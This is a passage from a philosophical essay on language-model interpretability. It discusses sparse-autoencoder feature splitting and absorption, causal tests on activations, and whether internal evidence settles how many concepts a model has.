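Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *c* is how active that feature is. For any activation, nearly all the *c*s are zero. The number of features that respond to a term may not be the number of concepts it expresses.

However, researchers choose the length of the list. With a short list, an autoencoder may have room for only one feature for Vantry. With a longer one, it may replace this feature with two, one for Vantry in newsletters and another for Vantry in official minutes. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two features would look exactly like Peter's two concepts, but the language model is the same in both cases, so its concepts can't have changed. Feature splitting is similar to removing contradictions by giving each use of a name its own number, as the observer does.

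In a related problem called absorption, a general feature for bridges may fail to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge because a more specific feature responds instead. An observer might then conclude that the model doesn't count the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, though some have proposed improvements.

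We can reduce the problem by testing how the features affect the model's inferences. Suppose that a longer list contains separate newsletter and minutes features. If the model uses either feature to answer questions about both documents, we have no reason to count two concepts. If changing the newsletter feature affects only what the model infers from the newsletter, and the model fails to combine the documents until we tell it that there is one Vantry, the split probably reflects a division in the model.

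### Reading the internal evidence

Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test whether an error comes from misrepresentation. We check whether the probe reads the wrong value when the model makes the mistake, correct that value, and see whether the mistake disappears. In the Vantry case, the model combined the documents 60% of the time, so we would examine the 40% of conversations in which it failed. If the Lisbon trip and the permits had different IDs in those conversations, and giving them the same ID produced the right answer, then the model had probably treated Vantry as two people. If they already had the same ID, the model had linked the information it needed to one person, and its failure looks like a lapse.

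Research on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises, shows that a model can lapse in this way. According to Millière and Buckner, language models can form a circuit (a group of connected components) that handles such arguments whatever their subject. But other parts of the model, which store knowledge of the world, can override the circuit when the conclusion conflicts with that knowledge. An observer who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model couldn't make the inference, whereas finding the circuit would show that it could.

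Reading the model's written reasoning is no substitute for this. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether this reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. A model might write "these are the same person" without the sentence affecting its answer, or it might rely on that information without writing it down.

Internal evidence can therefore distinguish explanations that fit the same answers, but it doesn't settle what to count. Activations for "Vantry" in two documents will almost never be identical, because they include information about the surrounding text. If two activations are 80% alike on some measure, that figure doesn't determine whether they are one representation in two contexts or two similar representations. We could ask whether exchanging them affects the model's inferences, or whether information attached to one is available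 through the other. These are good questions, but they closely resemble the test of whether an agent trades on identity. Someone who counts concepts by their origin or referent would ask different questions and might get a different number from the same measurements.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect that whether models have beliefs will be easier to settle for those who define beliefs by internal representations than for interpretationists, because we can inspect everything inside a model. This is an advantage even though a model's internals are harder to understand than to inspect. Unlike with a model, researchers can't change a single belief in Peter's head and then ask him about Paris.

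An interpretationist could respond that a model's answers after we change its activations are also behaviour, and that a complete interpretation should cover them. Internal evidence would then be part of the behavioural evidence, and she could keep her view that a complete tie between interpretations leaves nothing to discover. But she could no longer claim that we can count a model's concepts just by talking to it. Block's machine and a language model might give the same answers in every conversation, and we would have to change something inside them to find that the model has a representation of Vantry and the machine has a list of replies.
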